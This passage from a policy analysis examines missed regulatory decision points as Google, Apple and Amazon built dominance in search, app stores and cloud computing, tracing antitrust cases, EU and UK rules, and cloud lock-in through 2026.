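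The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020, almost eight years after the FTC closed its case. In an amended complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) argued that people rarely change a default, so being the default gives a search engine "de facto exclusivity", especially on phones. The FTC's lawyers had made a similar argument in 2012, but its economists had argued the opposite. In March 2021, after Politico published their memos, the FTC told a House hearing that it should examine its past decisions, as Marketplace's *The FTC had a monopoly lawsuit against Google in its sights* (2021) reported.

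Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. He found that for more than a decade Google had paid billions to be the default on browsers and phones, and that this kept rivals from gathering the data they needed to improve and discouraged new companies from entering. His ruling undercuts the economists' claim that switching was too easy for defaults to matter. It does not prove that the FTC would have won in 2013, because he had many more years of evidence.

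In September 2025, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on remedies in the Google search case. His order, which lasts six years, requires Google to end exclusive contracts for its search engine, its Chrome browser and its AI products, including the Gemini app. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results and ads while they build their own systems. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or show choice screens, and he let it keep paying for default placement, provided that no payment depends on keeping that placement for more than a year.

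He explained that a ban on payments would cause substantial and sometimes "crippling" harm to the companies that receive them. Browser makers, phone makers and carriers had come to depend on Google's money, which is the entrenchment that Collingridge described. Some of this dependence existed before the FTC decided. According to Search Engine Land, Google had agreed in late 2011 to pay Mozilla $300 million a year. The FTC's inaction allowed the dependence to grow for more than a decade.

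The delay also didn't make the future easier to predict. Mehta complained that he had to "gaze into a crystal ball", and Heyer had made a similar point by quoting Yogi Berra. No witness at the first trial had described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but chatbots were central to the remedies hearings in 2025. By then it was clear whether mobile search mattered, but the court had to predict how chatbots would affect search.

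Mehta included AI products so that Google could not use its dominance in search to dominate AI as well. The government wanted the order to cover anything that used generative AI, which would have included features in Gmail and Google Photos, while Google proposed a short list of products. In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia limited it to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since accused the enforcers of demanding more than the judge ordered.

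### The advertising case and the appeals

The Justice Department had asked Judge Brinkema to make Google sell part of its advertising technology business. In an order that became public on 16 September 2026, she refused and imposed rules on Google's conduct instead. Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* describes these as limits on Google's ability to favour itself and the ads that run through its own servers. The Justice Department welcomed the order but did not rule out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

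Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges found serious violations but left Google able to repeat them. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. The DoubleClick acquisition supports his criticism in one respect. When the FTC voted on it in 2007, stopping the purchase would have kept the two companies separate. Nearly nineteen years later, separating them required dismantling a working business, and a judge who had already ruled against Google was unwilling to order it.

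The search case is now before an appeals court. The enforcers have asked the court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep paying to be the default search engine (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states warn that Google will otherwise be free to buy future defaults with the proceeds of its past violations (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to throw out the whole ruling, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

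If Google wins its appeal, the best evidence that its default contracts did harm will be much weaker, and so will the claim that the FTC missed something important in 2013. But the appeal cannot change what information the commissioners had at the time. Nobody voted to make Google dominant, and most people used it because it worked well, but the FTC did make explicit choices as Google's power grew. In 2007 the commissioners read a colleague's proposal for a firewall and closed the case without one. In 2013 they chose to leave Google's exclusive phone contracts in place, although their own lawyers had advised ending them.

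## App stores: Apple and its regulators from 2007 to 2026

Google's growth put two formal decisions in front of American officials, but Apple's control over iPhone software did not. Between 2007 and 2015, federal agencies examined who controls phones and apps at least five times, but each time they were considering one company's complaint or one disputed rule. No agency ruled on the general question of who may decide what software people install on a phone.

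Apple began selling the iPhone on 29 June 2007, without any apps from other developers. When the App Store opened in July 2008, it was the only place where iPhone owners could get these apps. Apple reviewed every app before it went on sale and kept 30 per cent of the price.

### The 2007 campaign for open phones

In early 2007, mobile carriers largely decided what an American phone could do. In *Wireless Carterfone* (2007), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, compared their control over the devices attached to their networks with AT&T's in the 1950s. He wrote that carriers made manufacturers cripple useful features or leave them out.

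On 20 February 2007, the internet-calling company Skype took a similar complaint to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. According to the FCC's *Petition of Skype Communications S.A.R.L* (2015), Skype asked the agency to extend its 1968 Carterfone ruling, which had opened the wired telephone network to other companies' equipment, to wireless networks. It also asked for a review of the carriers' practices and an industry-led body to keep networks open. As Public Knowledge explained it, the proposal would have let people attach any device and use any application that did not harm the network.

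Skype argued that restrictions on equipment had done limited harm while people only made voice calls, but that smartphones would change this, according to InternetNews' *Skype Gets a Tongue Lashing*. Verizon Wireless answered that Skype had failed to make a case for "sweeping and intrusive regulation".

Skype had hoped for more than "a slice of spectrum here and there" (RCR Wireless, *Skype's rallying cry*), but the FCC applied openness rules to only one block of spectrum. On 31 July 2007, it set the rules for auctioning airwaves that television stations were giving up. The winner of the "C Block", about a third of the spectrum on sale, would have to let customers use the devices and applications of their choice. Google had promised to bid at least $4.6 billion if the FCC attached four openness conditions, and the FCC adopted the two on devices and applications. Verizon won most of the block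 in March 2008.

The FCC never ruled on Skype's petition. In April 2008, its chairman, Kevin Martin, said at a wireless trade show that the agency should reject it because the industry was already opening up, as Svensson reported for the Associated Press. In 2015 Microsoft, which had bought Skype, asked to withdraw the petition because many of its facts were out of date, and the FCC closed the file after eight years.

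The C Block conditions restrained carriers. In 2012 Verizon paid $1.25 million to settle an FCC investigation into whether it had asked Google to block apps that shared a phone's connection with a computer. But the conditions applied only to holders of the spectrum licences, and Apple held none, so it could have kept the same apps out of its own store without breaking any FCC rule.

Apple had persuaded AT&T, the iPhone's only American carrier until 2011, to leave the phone's design and software to Apple. Anyone who shared Wu's concerns could easily have seen this as progress, because it moved control over software from the carrier to the manufacturer. In July 2007 the iPhone was a month old and had no app store, so the FCC had little chance of foreseeing the consequences. Its failure to cover makers of operating systems therefore does not count as a missed decision point.

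### Zittrain's warning and Apple's reasons

The danger was easier to see by 2008, when the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain published *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*. He contrasted the Apple II computer of 1977, for which anyone could write programs, with the iPhone, which Apple could change remotely after selling it. He called devices like the iPhone "tethered appliances" and expected people frightened by viruses to prefer them. He feared that outsiders would invent less and that governments would use the manufacturer's control for their own purposes.

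He was wrong to fear that such devices would stifle outside invention, at least on the iPhone, since developers added tens of thousands of apps to the App Store within a year. His concern about governments proved more accurate. In 2017 Apple removed apps for bypassing internet censorship from its Chinese store because Chinese law required it.

Apple had serious reasons for its rules. Steve Jobs, its chief executive, wrote in October 2007 that the company was trying to open the iPhone to developers while protecting users from viruses, malware and attacks on their privacy, and that these aims conflicted. Reviewing apps also meant that most apps in the store worked. The research firm Gartner estimated that iPhones made up only about 8 per cent of smartphones sold worldwide in 2008 and 14 per cent in 2009, and anyone who disliked Apple's rules could buy a BlackBerry or a Nokia instead.

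These reasons justify reviewing apps more than they justify a single store or a 30 per cent commission, since a company can check software for safety without selling it. Apple's share of phones understated its importance to developers. In February 2011, the research firm IHS estimated that the App Store had taken about 83 per cent of all money spent in mobile app stores in 2010. A regulator could have found that figure at the time, although a court might have refused to treat app stores as a separate market.

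### The rejected Google Voice app, 2009

Google Voice gave people one telephone number for all their phones and cheap international calls. In July 2009, the press reported that Apple had refused the iPhone version and removed similar apps by other developers. On 31 July the FCC wrote to Apple, AT&T and Google, citing those reports and its open file on Skype's petition. It asked Apple why it had refused the app, whether AT&T had been involved, and what standards Apple used to approve apps.

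Apple replied in August that it had not rejected Google Voice and was still studying it, because the app replaced the iPhone's own screens for calls and messages. Google told the FCC that Apple had rejected the app. Apple also wrote that it had not consulted AT&T about the decision, although it had agreed not to allow internet calls over AT&T's mobile network without the carrier's permission.

Apple's reply also described its review system. More than 40 full-time reviewers handled about 8,500 new apps and updates a week, and Apple sent back roughly a fifth of them. From August 2009, the FCC had Apple's written account of how the company decided which software could run on its phones.

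AT&T agreed in October 2009 to allow internet calls over its network, and Apple approved Google Voice in November 2010. The FCC took no action against Apple, which remained free to reject other apps.

### Programming tools, 2010

In April 2010, Apple changed its contract with developers to require them to write iPhone apps in one of a few programming languages. This ruled out tools that converted software from other systems, including one that Adobe was about to release for its Flash format. Such tools let developers write an app once and sell it for several kinds of phone, so banning them could make developers less likely to support Apple's rivals. Jobs argued that the tools produced poor apps and left Apple waiting for another company to support new iPhone features.

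Adobe complained to American antitrust officials, according to press reports. In May the *New York Post* reported that the Justice Department and the FTC were discussing which of them would open an inquiry. The European Commission also began looking at the restriction.

In September 2010, Apple dropped its restrictions on third-party development tools, as long as the apps made with them did not download code after review. It also published its review guidelines for the first time. The European Commission announced that it would close its inquiry, and the American agencies never announced a case. Developers could now use Adobe's tools to make iPhone apps, but Apple kept its power to approve apps and its single store.

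### Subscriptions, 2011

On 15 February 2011, Apple announced terms for newspapers, magazines, music and video services that sold subscriptions in their apps. It would take 30 per cent of each subscription bought in an app. Publishers could sell subscriptions on their own websites without paying Apple, but they could not link to those websites from their apps or charge more in the app than elsewhere.

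Rhapsody, a music service, protested publicly that it could not afford the charge. Within days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Justice Department and the FTC had begun a preliminary look at the terms. A service that needed $9 a month from each subscriber had to charge about $12.86 in the app, and the price rule required it to charge at least that much on its own website.

In June, Apple dropped the price rule, and again neither agency announced a case. Apple kept its commission and its ban on links, and in July Amazon removed the button in its Kindle app that took readers to its bookshop.

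Jobs had written in an email early in 2011 that Apple's charge was "prohibitive for many things", but Congress published the email only in 2020. In July 2011, Phil Schiller, a senior Apple executive, emailed colleagues to ask whether the 30 per cent rate would last. He suggested that Apple could consider 25 or even 20 per cent once the store was making more than $1 billion a year in profit. His email became public at a trial in 2021. The two emails belong in the as-of-date file only if the agencies could have demanded them, which would have required a formal investigation.

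### Music apps, 2015

Apple launched its own music service in June 2015 at $9.99 a month. Spotify charged the same on its website but $12.99 in its iPhone app. After Apple took its 30 per cent commission, Spotify kept $9.09, less than it received from the cheaper subscription on the web. If Spotify had matched Apple's price in the app, it would have kept $6.99.

Music companies complained, and Reuters reported in July that the FTC was asking whether Apple's rules for rival music apps broke the law. Senator Al Franken urged the agency and the Justice Department to investigate. The FTC never announced a result. In 2016 Apple halved its commission on subscriptions after their first year, but it still prohibited links to cheaper offers.

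Spotify took the matter to the European Commission in 2019. In March 2024, nearly nine years after the FTC's inquiry, the Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for preventing music services from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere.

### Why nobody took up the general question

The FCC's powers covered carriers, and it regulated even them cautiously. In December 2010, it prohibited mobile carriers from blocking apps that competed with their own calling services, but exempted how they ran app stores. The antitrust agencies could investigate Apple, but American law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with. To challenge Apple's single app store, they would have had to define a market, prove that Apple monopolised it and show harm. The research firm comScore put Apple's share of American smartphone users at about 25 per cent in early 2010.

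The complaints were also narrow. Google wanted its app approved, Adobe wanted to sell its tool, and publishers wanted to set their own prices. Apple could satisfy much of each complaint by changing one decision or clause, after which the agency had less reason to continue. None of these inquiries produced a ruling, so the next complainant had no precedent to cite.

One American body did consider whether phone owners may install what they like. In July 2010 the Librarian of Congress, advised by the US Copyright Office, ruled that people could break a phone's software locks to run lawfully obtained programs without violating the law against circumventing copyright protection. Apple had opposed this exemption. But the ruling did not require Apple to remove the locks, and few owners would risk damaging an expensive phone by breaking them.

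Congress had the authority throughout this period to set general rules for app stores. A bill to require companies like Apple to allow competing app stores passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 20 to 2 in February 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it.

The FTC is easier to fault for not challenging the ban on links than for not challenging the single store. In June 2011, it could have kept its inquiry open and asked Apple to let apps link to a website. Apple's rule was public, and changing it would have required little engineering work. The FTC's statute prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which can cover conduct that falls short of monopolisation, although the agency rarely relied on this power alone. A legal challenge could easily have failed, but asking carried much less risk. It is less clear whether links would have mattered, because Apple later allowed them in a way that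 gave developers almost no reason to use them.

### Epic's lawsuits

On 13 August 2020, Epic Games, the maker of the game Fortnite, deliberately broke Apple's and Google's payment rules by letting players pay it directly at a discount. Both companies removed Fortnite from their stores the same day, and Epic sued them.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in September 2021 that Epic had not proved Apple was a monopolist. She defined the market as payments in mobile games and put Apple's share at more than 55 per cent. She accepted Apple's security arguments for keeping a single store. But under California's law on unfair competition, she ordered Apple to let developers add buttons and links to other ways of paying. This supports the view that the FTC could have challenged Apple's ban on these links without proving a monopoly, although it would have relied on a different law.

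The order took effect in January 2024, after the appeals ended. According to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026), Apple allowed links but charged 27 per cent on purchases users made within seven days of tapping one. On a $10 purchase, the developer would pay Apple $2.70 and perhaps 30 cents to process the card, leaving the same $7 as before.

Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in wilful contempt in April 2025 and banned it from charging any commission on linked purchases. In December 2025, an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on fees went too far. Apple may recover costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support links, but only once the judge approves a rate. According to Indie Tooling, Apple proposed 15 per cent for standard apps in August 2026, and 10 or 5 per cent for some developers, while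 Epic argues for zero. Apple currently charges nothing on these purchases.

Constantin (2026), in *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*, reports that the justices took the case on 30 June 2026 and will hear it on 11 January 2027. The 2021 order did not cover commissions, so they must decide whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for breaking the spirit of an order that did not mention the conduct. If Apple wins, it must still allow links but will have more room to charge for them.

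In December 2023, a jury found that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps, even though Android phones could already run other app stores. The jury had heard evidence about Google's deals with phone makers and game developers. Apple, which mostly won a similar case, needed few such deals because it makes every iPhone and had never allowed another store on one. Under American antitrust law, it was easier to defend a system that had always been closed than restrictions on a nominally open one.

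### Europe's rules in advance

The European Union stopped relying on case-by-case lawsuits and adopted the Digital Markets Act, which designates companies as *gatekeepers* if they control an important route between businesses and users. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it meets tests of size and reach over three years. These include a market value of at least €75 billion or annual European turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company can contest the presumption.

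A gatekeeper must follow a fixed list of duties starting six months after designation, and regulators do not have to prove that each practice does harm. For Apple, the duties include allowing other app stores and letting developers tell customers about cheaper offers, which regulators call *steering*. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated violations.

The European Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act in September 2023. In January 2024, Apple announced that it would allow alternative stores and charge €0.50 a year for each installation above one million. Suppose an established games company had a free game with 25 million installations and €12 million in sales in a year. If the company had accepted the new terms, it would have owed Apple €12 million, all of the game's sales. It would have had no reason to put the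 game on another store, even though it was allowed to.

The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting how app developers could steer customers to offers outside the App Store. Apple relaxed the restrictions but added a more complicated set of fees. According to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), Apple repeatedly opened its system under pressure but added terms that preserved some control, so regulators began asking whether competitors could succeed as well as whether they could enter the market.

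In August 2026, Apple (2026) announced simpler terms, which took effect on 1 October:

| How an EU developer sells | Standard commission | Reduced commission | Kept from a €10 sale at the standard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store, Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% | €7.40 |
| App Store, another payment system in the app | 20% | 10% | €8.00 |
| App Store, link to a website | 15% | 10% | €8.50 |
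| Another app store or a website | 5% | None | €9.50 |

Developers must still pay for card processing out of the last three amounts. The reduced rates apply to small businesses, members of some other Apple programmes and subscriptions after their first year. Apple says this covers the vast majority of developers. The 5 per cent commission replaces the per-installation charge, so the invented game would owe €600,000 instead of €12 million.

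Apple also allowed more kinds of organisations to run a store. It still checks every app for basic functions and serious threats, wherever people get it, so it can still block apps distributed outside its own store. Separating these checks from the sale of apps weakens the argument that security requires a single store.

Tsai (2026), in *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, welcomed the simpler terms but thought the EU had been tricked or had surrendered. He quoted a commenter who believed developers should be able to reach iPhone users without any contract with Apple. Alex Moore of Open Web Advocacy told Xinhua that a commission on sales in other stores still gives Apple a major advantage over them. But Paulo Trezentos, who runs one of those stores, Aptoide, thought ending the installation fee could make competition fairer.

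### Britain's rules for individual companies

The UK took a more tailored approach. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company as having *strategic market status* in a particular digital activity, which lets the CMA set conduct rules for the company in that activity. According to the CMA (2026), the company must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in the activity, but designation does not imply wrongdoing. Designation lasts five years and does not by itself impose a list of duties. The CMA must consult on each rule separately.

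The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms on 22 October 2025, after finding that between 90 and 100 per cent of British mobile devices ran on one or the other. The CMA's *Apple's mobile platform* lists the steps that followed. In April 2026, the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from Apple on how it reviews and ranks apps, uses developers' data and handles requests for access to iPhone features. In June it proposed that Apple must let developers direct users to offers outside the App Store, and in October it proposed access to the chip that iPhones use for contactless payments.

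The steering proposal also covers fees, because removing the ban alone would achieve little (Wolters Kluwer, *The CMA's Steering Fee Framework for Apple and Google*). Apple would have to charge less for linked purchases than its current commissions (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator proposes letting developers steer users off Apple and Google payments*). Apple called the plan "highly intrusive" and a form of price regulation (iClarified, 2026, *Apple Tells UK Regulator App Store Proposals Constitute Price Regulation*). By early December 2026, the CMA had published the responses to its consultation but no final decision.

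### Would other stores have made a difference?

Alternative stores have grown slowly so far. Epic hoped for 100 million installations of its mobile store by the end of 2024 but reached about 29 million, including those on Android. The software company MacPaw closed its European iPhone store, Setapp Mobile, in February 2026, blaming Apple's complex and changing terms. The new terms have applied only since October, so it is too early to judge them.

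Android offers a longer test, because its users have been able to install apps from outside Google's store since its early years. Yet the CMA's *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026) describes that store as by far the main way to reach Android users. Android is an imperfect guide to what an open iPhone would have become, because Google's store comes preinstalled on most Android phones sold outside China and Google's illegal conduct also held competitors back. Still, it suggests that if iPhone users had gained only the right to install other software in 2009 or 2011, most would probably have kept using Apple's store. A rule that allowed links and limited what Apple could charge for them would have relied less on people changing their habits and could have lowered developers' costs sooner.

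## Cloud platforms: dependence built through purchasing

Amazon became the largest supplier of cloud computing without a major merger for regulators to review. Its position was built one contract at a time by customers, most of whom were choosing where to run a website or store files. Any missed decision points are therefore more likely to be in purchasing rules and contract terms than in a competition agency's records.

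Amazon Web Services (AWS) began renting out storage over the internet in March 2006, and that August it began renting out computers at 10 cents an hour. A start-up could open an account in an afternoon instead of buying machines it might never need. Microsoft launched its rival service, Azure, commercially in 2010. According to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020.

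### How renting turns into dependence

Renting a plain computer creates little dependence, because a program that runs on one supplier's machine will usually run on another's. Dependence grows when customers adopt services that only one supplier offers. Amazon's database DynamoDB, for example, saves a customer from hiring people to maintain a database. But the customer's programs have to send it requests in Amazon's own format, so moving to a different database means rewriting and retesting those programs.

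Suppliers also charge *egress fees* for moving data out of their data centres. Amazon at first charged 20 cents a gigabyte in both directions. In July 2011 it stopped charging to move data in but kept charging to move it out.

At Amazon's 2025 list prices, a public agency with 500 terabytes on AWS would pay about $11,000 a month for storage and a fee of about $29,000 to transfer everything out once. If the agency also needed ten developers for a year to rewrite its programs, at $150,000 each, abolishing the transfer fee would cut the cost of leaving by only about 2 per cent. The fee matters more if the agency wants to use two clouds at once, because the agency pays every time data moves between them. Sending 50 terabytes a month to a second cloud would cost about $52,000 a year.

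Large customers often sign committed-spend agreements, in which they promise to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a discount. If the agency has promised $3 million a year and spends exactly that, moving $600,000 of work to a rival that is 20 per cent cheaper would add $480,000 to its bills, because it would still owe Amazon the full $3 million. The agency is free of this commitment when the agreement ends, but by then its staff may have spent years learning Amazon's tools, and it may be recruiting people who already know them.

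Network effects are weaker on cloud platforms than among the forty medical practices. A hospital gains little directly when another hospital joins AWS, although both benefit from a larger pool of trained engineers and compatible software. Most of the lock-in comes from what each customer has built on the platform, so a customer can reduce its own dependence without persuading anyone else to move.

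### What purchasers knew, and what they asked for

In 2006, a purchaser had little reason to worry about a new service with few customers. That changed in February 2009, when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Above the Clouds*, a widely read report on cloud computing. A dozen professors and graduate students had discussed the subject for six months, according to a 2009 Berkeley Lab news item with the same title. IT World Canada's *Cloud computing lessons from UC Berkeley* lists the ten obstacles they identified, with data lock-in second, after the risk of outages.

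The Berkeley group warned that customers who could not easily move their data and programs elsewhere would be exposed to price rises, unreliable service and suppliers going out of business. Their example was The Linkup, a storage company that closed in August 2008 after losing access to as much as 45 per cent of its customers' data. They proposed standard interfaces so that the same software could run on several clouds. They expected suppliers to object that this would drive prices down until no supplier made a profit, and answered that suppliers could still compete on quality.

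The US government adopted a "Cloud First" policy in December 2010. Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer, told each agency to choose three services and move one to the cloud within a year and the other two within 18 months. In his strategy of February 2011, he estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion yearly IT spending could move to the cloud. He recognised that common standards would let agencies change suppliers, and he gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology the job of developing them, but agencies had no deadline for showing that they could switch.

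In September 2010, the US National Archives was already warning agencies that a lack of portability standards could make it difficult to remove records from a cloud. It offered model contract wording that required suppliers to keep federal records retrievable and to hand over permanent records in a format the Archives accepted. In July 2012, Congress's audit office listed portability among the common difficulties agencies had reported.

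Britain went somewhat further. It opened an online catalogue of approved cloud services, G-Cloud, in February 2012, and told central government departments in May 2013 to consider public cloud services before other options. G-Cloud limited contracts to 12 months at first and later to 24, and required suppliers to describe how a customer could leave. Short contracts are the kind of correctable decision that Collingridge recommended. But when a contract ends, a department still has little freedom to switch if rewriting its software would cost more than a new supplier would save it, and nobody had to check that customers could actually leave in the way a supplier described.

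### Would a portability clause have been feasible?

"Portability" can mean several things, and around 2011 some were much easier to put in a contract than others.

| Possible requirement | Feasible around 2011? | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Export all data in a documented format | Yes, and the National Archives had drafted similar wording | Mostly staff time |
| Restore the data elsewhere once a year as a test | Yes, for ordinary files and common databases | Transfer fees, staff time and a few days' use of other computers |
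| Use only software that also runs on a second cloud | Partly, if the agency avoided proprietary services | Extra staff to run databases and other tools |
| Use interfaces that every supplier shares | No, because suppliers had not agreed on any | Unknown, and possibly slower improvement |

The first two requirements would have been cheap. The Berkeley group put the price of transferring data at $100 to $150 a terabyte, so a yearly test with 10 terabytes would have cost an agency $1,000 to $1,500 in fees. The third would have meant giving up part of what made the cloud attractive. If it had added 5 per cent to the cost of the $20 billion of work that Kundra thought could move to the cloud, agencies would have paid an extra $1 billion a year. That percentage is invented, and Croy's objection applies to it, since nobody in 2011 could have said how much flexibility was worth. But an agency could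 have reserved this requirement for the few systems whose loss would have hurt it most.

There was also some software to build on. By 2009, an open-source program called Eucalyptus let organisations run Amazon's basic interfaces, for renting machines and storing files, on their own computers. It could not have kept up with every service Amazon later added.

American and British purchasers therefore missed a decision point about their own dependence. They had the authority to write contract terms, a warning from 2009 and, in the American case, model wording from 2010, but they acted too weakly. The decision point lasted for years, because before building each new system, an agency could again ask for a tested way to leave the provider.

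Such clauses would have been much less likely to change who dominated the market. Private companies provided most of Amazon's early business and would have remained free to build on its proprietary services. Government demand might have encouraged suppliers to agree on standards, but that would have required several uncertain steps.

The US Defense Department later showed that even a very large buyer could change course. In 2018 it sought a single supplier for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It chose Microsoft in 2019, Amazon sued, and the department cancelled the contract in 2021. In December 2022 it split a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. This gave officials a choice of supplier for each new project, although software written for one supplier's cloud still could not easily be moved to another's.

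### Europe tries voluntary codes, then binding rules

A legislature could set terms for the whole market, which no single purchaser could do. In 2018 the European Union adopted a regulation on the free flow of data that covered switching between cloud providers, and asked the industry to write its own voluntary codes of conduct. The European Commission concluded in 2022 that the codes' effect had been limited.

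The EU's Data Act replaced this approach with binding rules, which have applied since 12 September 2025. A supplier can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Suppliers may charge a departing customer only what the move costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for the move at all. They can still charge cost price for transfers between two clouds that a customer uses at the same time, and penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

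The Data Act requires suppliers of basic computing to help a departing customer get comparable results elsewhere, but suppliers of more elaborate, proprietary services mainly have to provide open interfaces and exportable data. The customer still has to rewrite any program that depends on a feature the new supplier lacks.

The rules did produce one measure that purchasers could have requested much earlier. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), AWS has published a register of the formats in which customers can export data from its more than 200 services. Describing export formats takes little new technology, and Amazon had far fewer services in 2011.

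In 2018 the EU knew that switching was a problem and had the authority to write binding rules, but it chose voluntary codes. That choice is a good candidate for a missed decision point, again because the measure was too weak. In the seven years before binding rules applied, companies built more systems that would be expensive to move.

### What the British investigation found

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* shows how long regulators can take to establish the facts. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began studying cloud services in October 2022 and referred the market to the CMA a year later. The CMA published its final decision on 31 July 2025. If cloud spending grew by nearly 30 per cent a year throughout, it roughly doubled while the two agencies investigated.

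The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. Google came third with 5 to 10 per cent. Microsoft's share had grown since 2020 and Amazon's had fallen. Both companies had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

Less than 1 per cent of customers changed supplier each year. Large customers were more likely to use several clouds, but generally still spent most of their money with one. The CMA blamed egress fees, technical differences between clouds and a shortage of staff with transferable skills. It also found that many customers thought the costs of switching or adding a second cloud outweighed the benefits.

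The CMA rejected some complaints against the big suppliers. Committed-spend agreements influenced where customers placed their work, but the CMA concluded that rivals could still compete profitably against these agreements. It reached a similar conclusion about suppliers' free credits, but warned that these could become harmful if they grew.

Microsoft's software licences concerned it more. Many organisations had relied on Windows Server and Microsoft's database software long before they used a cloud. Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for this software than it charged customers who ran it on Azure. Dependence on the older software could therefore steer customers towards Azure. Microsoft could change its licence prices without rewriting any software, whereas changing a proprietary database format would require rewriting.

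The CMA calculated that if cloud prices were 5 per cent above a competitive level, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. It offered this as an illustration and did not estimate the actual overcharge. Some prices had risen and others had fallen, and customers told the CMA that they valued the quality and new features.

### Barnett's case that there is little lock-in

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues instead that new suppliers keep entering the market and that customers use several clouds, which they could not easily do if they were locked in.

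The changes in market share give him some support. The market grew by nearly 30 per cent a year, making it about 2.8 times as large in 2024 as in 2020, so almost two-thirds of the spending in 2024 was in addition to the 2020 level. Suppliers had to win that business, and Microsoft and Google evidently won some that might have gone to Amazon.

But market shares can change a great deal without any existing customer leaving. Suppose supplier A has 45 per cent of a market worth 100. The market grows to 280, and A wins 30 per cent of the growth. A's share falls to 35 per cent even if every old customer stays and spends as much as before. Suppliers can therefore compete for new work while old work remains strongly locked in, so falling shares don't show whether customers can leave.

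The switching rate is more direct evidence. At 1 per cent a year, fewer than one customer in ten would change supplier in a decade. This would be unsurprising if all the suppliers were equally good, but it is harder to reconcile with the two leaders' high returns, which ought to give rivals room to attract their customers with lower prices.

Barnett's point about using several clouds is strongest for large companies. A bank that already runs serious work on both AWS and Azure has trained staff and working connections on each, so it can threaten to shift its spending. The CMA found that this was uncommon among small and medium-sized customers.

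New suppliers have entered mainly by renting out specialised chips for AI. The CMA found that few customers other than AI developers used these services, and that the services were no substitute for general cloud infrastructure. So a tax office cannot move its records system to a company that mostly rents out chips for training AI models. Barnett's argument is therefore fairly strong for customers choosing where to put a new system, but much weaker for those with ten years of existing software.

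### The October 2025 outage

On the night of 19 October 2025, US Pacific time, a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia showed how many organisations depended on them. Amazon traced the fault to two automated programs that updated the internet address of its database service, DynamoDB, in the wrong order and left it blank. Engineers restored DynamoDB in under three hours, but full recovery took more than 14 hours because other Amazon systems relied on it.

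Snapchat, Signal and Fortnite failed, as did websites of Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority. Ookla's Downdetector site received more than 17 million complaints about faults involving over 3,500 companies. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. The width of that range mostly reflects how little anyone knew about who depended on what.

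A fault in Virginia caused British services to fail partly because Amazon ran some worldwide functions there, including changes to customers' access permissions. A British customer that kept all its data in London could still have needed Virginia for some tasks. Since January 2025, the British Treasury had been able to bring companies under direct supervision by designating them as critical suppliers to the financial sector. It had designated none by the time Lloyds' customers lost access.

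An outage shows which customers cannot do without a supplier for a day, but not how much it would cost them to leave with a year's notice, which is what determines lock-in. A shop that could move to another cloud in a month would still go down when its current one failed. Guarding against outages can even increase dependence, since a customer that copies its systems to a second Amazon region is safer from a local fault but has built more on Amazon.

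Leaving Amazon would not have guaranteed better service, since Azure had a large outage nine days later. Amazon's cloud revenue was 24 per cent higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, so the failure caused no visible loss of customers. They may have forgiven a rare fault, found the alternatives no safer or been unable to move, but revenue figures don't show which.

### Britain accepts voluntary steps

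In July 2025, the group that ran the British investigation recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should have strategic market status in cloud services. It called this "the only effective remedy capable of comprehensively addressing" the problems it had found.

The board chose a different course in March 2026. It accepted voluntary steps from both companies and opened no strategic market status investigation into their cloud services. The CMA set out what they had promised:

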